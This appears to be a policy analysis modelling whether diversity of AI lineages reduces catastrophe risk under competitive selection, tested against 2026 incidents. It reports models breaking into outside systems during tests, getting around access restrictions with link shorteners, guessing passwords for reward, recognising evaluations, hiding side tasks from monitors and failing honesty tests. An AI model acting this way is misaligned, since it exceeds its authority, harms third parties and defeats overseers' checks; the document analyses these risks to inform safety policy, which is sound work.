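Selection might also spread traits that make systems safer, in which case b is negative and diversity helps more as time passes. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* predicts that selection for usefulness will produce submissive and even sycophantic systems. Sycophancy also has dangers, because a system that tells operators what they want to hear may not report a fault. But if those dangers add less than 2 points a year, b stays below a and diversity always helps.

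*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), by contrast, considers it plausible that evolution favoured vengefulness, deception and aggression in humans. It says that training AI systems in competitive settings with many agents could favour the same traits, but it does not measure this effect.

In the model by Lo and Zhao, helping humans insures a lineage against crashes but uses a fraction c of its resources. If people's only reward for helpful systems is to restore them first, selection favours helping in at most a fraction p/c of actions, where p is the chance of a crash per generation. In the running example, a crash hazard of 5% a year is 1.25% per three-month generation. If helping uses 10% of a lineage's resources, the limit is one action in eight.

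That limit disappears if people also reward helpful systems in normal times by enough to offset the disadvantage of helping. Selection then favours systems that always help. Paying customers may already provide such rewards, but only for the kinds of help they can see. When Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of assumptions without these rewards, selection favoured some helpful behaviour in 8% of them and enough for the human population to survive in 2%. Nearly all combinations passed when Lo and Zhao made the assumptions more favourable in four ways at once. These percentages reflect the ranges they chose and are not probabilities, but they show that dependence on humans does not guarantee a negative b.

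### Four combinations of danger and selection

The length of the danger and the speed of selection can combine in four ways, and diversity does something different in each.

The case for hedging is strongest when the danger is short and selection is slow. In one such scenario, three companies race through an 18-month takeoff while long contracts keep hospitals and grid operators with their suppliers. At s = 0.2, a power-seeking trait grows from 2% to only 6% of systems. In the tenth month, a new kind of cyberattack disables the most popular model, but grid operators that use a different lineage keep the power on. Having five lineages cuts the chance of catastrophe over the period from 7.2% to 4.4%.

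Selection could also be very fast during the same 18 months. Suppose businesses hire AI agents on an online marketplace, drop the least profitable ones every week, and copy the instructions of the best. If s is 0.2 per week, the habit of taking unnecessary access spreads from 2% to half of all agents in about four and a half months, and T* is less than six months. Each unusual design that a new developer lists adds another habit for businesses to copy. The chance of catastrophe over the 18 months is about 15% with five lineages and 7% with one. But if the weekly selection happens inside each company's own test suite, a lone company would do it too, so b would be small and diversity between companies would still help.

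If takeoff stalls, the danger might last a long time while selection stays slow. In one such scenario, AI systems run much of the economy for thirty years, auditors check the access that agents request, and power-seeking gains a system almost nothing. At s = 0.02 per three months, T* is about 61 years, so diversity helps throughout. Diversity would have to be maintained, because a market can concentrate by chance alone in thirty years, and someone would have to pay for lineages that few customers choose. Even with five lineages, the running hazards give a 59% chance of catastrophe over thirty years, compared with 78% with one.

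The last case combines a long period of danger with fast selection. Governments agree on a common rule that stretches takeoff to 69 months, but companies still compete for customers, and agents that take more access finish more jobs. At s = 0.5, the trait reaches half of all systems in under two years. Having five lineages raises the chance of catastrophe over the period from 25% to 42%. Going back to one lineage would avoid this only if that lineage stayed safe. A better option might be to fund some spare lineages regardless of their sales, so that they are available after a shock but cannot grow by winning customers. Inspections that make power-seeking less profitable would also help, because lowering s from 0.5 to 0.2 would move the break-even horizon from 2.4 years to 6.1, just past the end of the takeoff.

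## What the two views predict and what has been observed

Nobody can measure the break-even horizon directly, because no catastrophe has happened and nobody has counted the power-seeking systems in use. But the two dangers should produce different patterns of smaller events, and companies and journalists recorded many such events in 2026.

If sudden catastrophe is the main danger, we should see the same failure in several lineages at about the same time, and models should change little in character between generations. If selection is the main danger, traits that help a model grow in use should become steadily more common. We should also see companies loosen their safety rules after rivals gain market share, and cautious companies lose customers.

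| What to look for | If sudden catastrophe is the main danger | If selection is the main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Failures across companies | The same failure in several lineages within weeks | Failures at different times, mostly in fast-growing lineages |
| Character of successive models | Little change, or no steady direction | Steady drift towards traits that win customers or pass tests |
| Safety rules | Change when companies discover a danger | Loosen after rivals gain |
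| Market share of cautious companies | Unrelated to caution | Falls |
| A bad trait that a company has found | Disappears from later models | Returns in a form that tests miss |

One year of evidence cannot settle which view is right. With the hazards in the running example, the chance of a year without catastrophe is 95% with one lineage and 97% with five, so a year without catastrophe supports neither view. Selection would also be hard to see, because a power-seeking trait that starts in 2% of systems reaches only 4.3% after four generations at s = 0.2, and 13% at s = 0.5.

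### Four break-ins and one contractor

In spring 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google got into outside organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. Four lineages failing in the same way within weeks looks like strong evidence that lineages have the same weaknesses.

A shared testing contractor is a simpler explanation for much of the likeness between the break-ins. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the contractor, Irregular, was behind the tests at all four companies and now calls the break-ins one issue. OpenAI said that, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the test machines had live internet access while the models' instructions described a simulation. Irregular told the developers in late July, and they went public one at a time over seven weeks, which made a single problem look like a series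 of breakouts.

The models may mostly have been doing what the testers asked. According to AzerNEWS's *Israeli cyber firm blamed for AI hacking breaches*, the publication Effort found that the test setup did not clearly define which systems the models could attack, and that the attacks stopped once engineers told the models to leave real systems alone. Effort blamed only the companies that ran the tests, which probably goes too far, since a more careful model might have stopped when its target turned out to be a working business.

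Four break-ins are stronger evidence of a flaw common to the models if each lineage was unlikely to break in under those conditions. If each had a 10% chance, four independent lineages would all break in 0.01% of the time, compared with about 6% if ρ = 0.6, so the break-ins would be strong evidence of a common flaw. If each had a 90% chance, the figures would be 66% and 80%, and the break-ins would provide almost no evidence about ρ.

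A high chance is more plausible because developers run these tests many times. News Anyway's *AI Model Containment Failures Expose Cracks in Frontier Safety Testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 tests and found three cases. If, for illustration, a model broke in once in every thousand tests with a live connection, a developer that ran 5,000 such tests would have a more than 99% chance of seeing at least one break-in.

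No figure is available for how many lineages faced the same faulty setup without breaking in. Irregular declined to say whether the problem had affected any of its other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

Similar failures in earlier years could have gone unnoticed. Anthropic found its cases by searching old records, starting on 23 July, and two of the three organisations had not known about the break-ins.

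The break-ins are better evidence about suppliers than about models. One contractor's mistake exposed four lineages to the same fault, and would have done so however differently their developers had trained them. Any estimate of ρ based only on models' answers to questions leaves out such common causes. The break-ins provide little evidence about selection, because a company with no rivals could have had the same accident.

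### Similar behaviour outside those tests

Other incidents have no known common contractor. The July break-in at Hugging Face, for example, began in OpenAI's own test environment. According to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had also interacted with US government websites in unexpected ways, but did not consider any of this a breach.

About two weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described related behaviour in Claude. The model submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic reported minimal real-world impact and rated these cases much less severe than the break-ins.

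Two lineages thus seem to share a tendency to get around obstacles in order to finish a task. But Anthropic may have looked harder for such behavior after OpenAI's announcement. The two companies were also reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had bypassed monitors or guardrails, and a search that large will turn up some resemblances by chance.

Models from different companies have shown similar problems before. In 2025 Anthropic tested its own models and OpenAI's in simulated situations. It found none of them egregiously misaligned but saw concerning behaviour in all of them. Its researchers had some concerns about misuse and sycophancy in every model except OpenAI's o3.

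These similarities are consistent with both views. Lineages that share a tendency could fail together, which makes a sudden catastrophe more likely. If they share it because every company rewards its agents for finishing tasks, competition could have produced it in all of them.

### Alignment ratings from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1

Selection predicts steady change, so the best test is to repeat one measurement over several model generations. Anthropic comes closest to doing this. With each new model, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks and includes results from an automated behavioural audit. In the audit, an AI agent puts the model into simulated situations and scores its behaviour.

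Mythos and Fable are names for the same models with different safeguards. *Section 4a*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, quotes Anthropic as calling it the company's best-aligned model so far but also probably the one with the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic reasoned that a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the June card, places Mythos 5 slightly behind Mythos Preview. The other comparisons come from Anthropic's 2026 system cards for Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

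| Model (2026) | Behaviour compared with other Claude models | Anthropic's rating of alignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (spring) | Best so far | Probably the greatest of any model so far |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Slightly behind Mythos Preview, level with Opus 4.8 | Very low |
| Sonnet 5 (June) | Behind Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| Opus 5 (July) | Best so far | Very low |
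| Mythos 5.1 (September) | Slightly behind Opus 5, ahead of Mythos 5 | Low |

Over three generations of the Mythos line, behaviour got slightly worse and then better. The two measures closest to power-seeking also did not rise steadily. Mythos 5.1 tried to reach resources outside its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) about as often as Opus 5 and much less often than Mythos 5. It was slightly more willing than Opus 5 to bypass human approval, but less willing than Mythos 5. The behaviour of OpenAI's models improved with GPT-6 Astra and declined with GPT-6.1 Astra.

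The risk rating, however, rose from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the break-ins. It had published the "very low" rating for Opus 5 on 24 July, one day after it began to search its records. The higher rating therefore reflects what Anthropic discovered about its models, not a measured decline in their behaviour.

Better scores are also weak evidence against selection, because developers choose and train models partly by how they score. Models may also score better because they recognise that they are being tested. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that signs of this recognition were about 30% more common in Mythos Preview than in Opus 4.6, mostly because of how Mythos Preview phrased its refusals. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding that suppressing this recognition inside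 Opus 4.6 modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour.

Another objection, raised in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, is that the evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts slightly more leniently when told that Claude had written them.

### Which traits are growing?

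One change from 2026 closely resembles the running example of an agent that takes access it does not need. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that some practice tasks opened with a login screen but supplied no password, so models could earn a reward by guessing a common one. Anthropic then built a test to see whether the habit had spread to other computer tasks. Every Claude model it tested guessed passwords in every run, and Mythos 5.1 tried more serious ways around the barriers in about 20% of runs.

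Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs. The episode shows that a company can train an unwanted habit into a model without noticing, and can act against the habit after finding it. The older models guessed passwords too, so the finding reflects better monitoring more than a new trait in Mythos 5.1. The episode does not favour the selection view, because the cause was a reward in one company's training, and a developer with no competitors could have made the same mistake.

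Models have also become better at hiding what they do. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing a secret side task without detection. thezvi reports in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Mythos 5.2, released in November, was better still. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could control its written reasoning better than the model before it. General improvement in ability would explain all of this, and none of it shows that the models want to hide anything. But the improved ability to hide makes the other measurements less reliable.

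The clearest sign of drift is in refusals. In July, Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model Anthropic had tested. In September, Mythos 5.1 cooperated somewhat more readily. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that, in agent tests, the model refused malicious requests least often of the models evaluated and helped most often with legitimate security work. thezvi saw some further slippage in Mythos 5.2 but suspected that the model was often right and the scoring wrong.

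Customers probably do reward this trait, since a model that refuses less also gets more legitimate work done. For example, according to Mother Jones, the Intercept reported that the Pentagon wanted a custom tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates".

There are other explanations. The agent tests left out the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products, and a company that relies on separate filters may worry less about whether the model itself refuses. Opus 5 was also the best model so far, and models that follow a record are likely to look worse even if nothing systematic has changed.

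If the drift is real, it is towards obedience, which fits the expectation of Boudry and other critics of the selection argument that competition will favour compliant systems. A model that helps with malicious requests is more dangerous when people misuse it, but it is no more likely to try to escape control. The evidence therefore gives some support to the claim that competition changes models, but very little to the claim that it makes them seek power.

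### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Competition can also affect companies' rules. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped from its safety policy a commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's explanation for narrowing its safety policy pledge fits the selection view well. Shapero (2026), in *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*, quotes the company's argument that, if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reports in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that an executive made a similar point to TIME.

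The timing fits less well. If companies loosen their rules after rivals gain, Anthropic should have been falling behind, but its revenue was rising much faster than OpenAI's in the first half of 2026. Fear of falling behind later could also lead a company to loosen its rules, and the executive's remark about competitors "blazing ahead" suggests that it did.

Anthropic gave other reasons in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026). It said that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had moved slowly, and that no single company could meet some of the strictest security standards. Williams and Freund add in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because admitting it could trigger costly protections or a pause.

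They also think the change was smaller than it looked. The old policy let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them, so the pledge was always conditional, and the company kept the protections it already had. Anthropic also promised to try to match any competitor's more effective protections if it could do so at a similar cost, which would let good practices spread without any company losing customers. Practices spread in a similar way after Anthropic published its first policy in 2023, when 11 other companies adopted comparable ones.

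Williams and Freund worried that others would use the new policy as an excuse to weaken their own policies. OpenAI instead tightened its rules after the Hugging Face break-in.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions by 8 July, about one a month. The dates alone don't show whether the rules became looser or stricter, but rules can't hold a company back much if it rewrites them more often than it releases major models.

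thezvi reports that in November, the day after releasing Mythos 5.2, Anthropic acknowledged that it had met its threshold for accelerated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. Under the old policy, meeting a lower research threshold would have committed the company to make a full case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" and commits Anthropic only to pursue the goals in its own safety roadmap.

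### Pauses and a shelved model

Other decisions in 2026 went against commercial pressure. OpenAI stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, and later paused training of its most capable systems. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that training resumed only after the company cut off the models' internet access.

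OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026), the model had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. OpenAI said the model was not good enough at staying within its authority or at telling users what it had done. GPT-6.2 Astra came out seven weeks after the cancellation. OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that its new requirements slow releases.

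Anthropic took a similar step soon after its stock-market listing. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks (half a generation in the running example) and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Chief executive Dario Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

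A company that withholds a model because it exceeds its authority is selecting against power-seeking, as the domestication argument predicts. However, GPT-6.2 Astra may be better behaved or only better at passing the tests its predecessor failed, and OpenAI's own results cannot show which. The pauses do not support one view over the other, because people worried about a sudden catastrophe would want them just as much.

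Publicity may have played a part. Both companies were under scrutiny after the break-ins, OpenAI was raising money, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. According to Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026), Amodei promised at the listing on 19 November not to give in to commercial pressure. Ten days earlier, Anthropic had released new versions of Fable and Mythos and cut their standard price by 20%.

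Both companies have also called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei wants a law requiring risk assessments, independent tests, evaluators with the same access as employees, limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and measures to control the pace of development. A company that believes caution loses it customers would want a rule that also binds its rivals, but so would a company that simply feared a sudden catastrophe. A rule that slows everyone also helps the leaders keep their lead.

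### Did cautious companies lose customers?

The clearest loss came when the Pentagon cancelled its contract with Anthropic over the company's concerns about autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. OpenAI has a military contract worth up to $200 million. If Anthropic's was about as large, the loss was roughly 0.3% of its annualised revenue in July. Anthropic's market share grew anyway, and Mother Jones reports that its relations with the White House had much improved by September.

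OpenAI's experience looks more like the penalty that the selection view predicts for a company that holds back its best model. Its annualised revenue stayed flat for the two months after it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, while Anthropic's kept growing.

The comparison is weak. OpenAI released other models in October and early November, and customers may have left because they preferred Anthropic's products or distrusted OpenAI after the break-ins. Anthropic also presents itself as a cautious company, and it was gaining customers. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic's shares were up 8% when it announced its delay, so investors did not punish it either. A proper test would need one company that clearly took less care than the others while selling a comparable product, and no such company stands out in the 2026 record.

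### What each view recommends

If sudden catastrophe is the main danger, society should have more independent lineages now. The break-ins suggest that counting companies is the wrong way to measure independence, since four of them can depend on one contractor. Developers could use different testing firms, safety methods and training data, and governments could pay for reserve lineages that few customers choose.

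Developers could also vary which models do the testing. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environment. If those models share blind spots with the model in training, they may miss weaknesses that a rival company's models might find.

If selection is the main danger, the priority is to change what competition rewards. Binding rules would stop careless companies from taking customers from careful ones, and inspections would make hidden power-seeking less profitable. Large buyers could ask for models that report their actions honestly and stay within their authority. Developers could check whether their training tasks reward unwanted habits, as Anthropic did with the login screens.

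Rules that apply to everyone can reduce independence. If every developer must pass the same tests, every model may end up with the weaknesses those tests miss. This raises ρ, but the tests may still reduce the overall risk. Suppose that common tests cut each lineage's chance of failure, p, from 10% to 5% but made the lineages identical in the worst case (ρ = 1). All five would then fail in 5% of shocks, compared with 6% in the running example. If ρ starts at 0.6, common tests that lower p by more than 40% reduce the risk of total failure even if they make the lineages identical. Using several inspectors with different methods would preserve more independence.

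### Combining the two in sequence

There is a serious flaw in encouraging many lineages now, for their immediate protection, and then reducing their number before selection has had time to work. If a government waited about five years, until a power-seeking trait with s = 0.2 had reached half of all systems, and then picked one system at random, it would pick a power-seeking one half the time. Choosing by commercial success would make that more likely. Either way, the government would lose the protection of the other lineages.

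It seems better to keep the lineages and limit how much competition rewards their traits, starting early. If inspections that lower the growth advantage from 0.5 to 0.2 begin at once, the trait takes 4.9 years to reach half of all systems, compared with 3.4 years if they begin after one year. Each year of delay brings that point forward by about a year and a half. A one-year delay also shortens the break-even horizon from 6.1 years to 4.2.

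Independent lineages may take longer to build than inspections take to start, because a new developer needs money, data and computing power. That is a reason to begin both now, even if one expects the danger from selection to come later. If resources are short, separate testing contractors and better records of what training rewards are the better place to start, because they are relatively cheap and help against both dangers. A new frontier lineage costs much more, and it is worth the money only if it fails on different occasions from the others.
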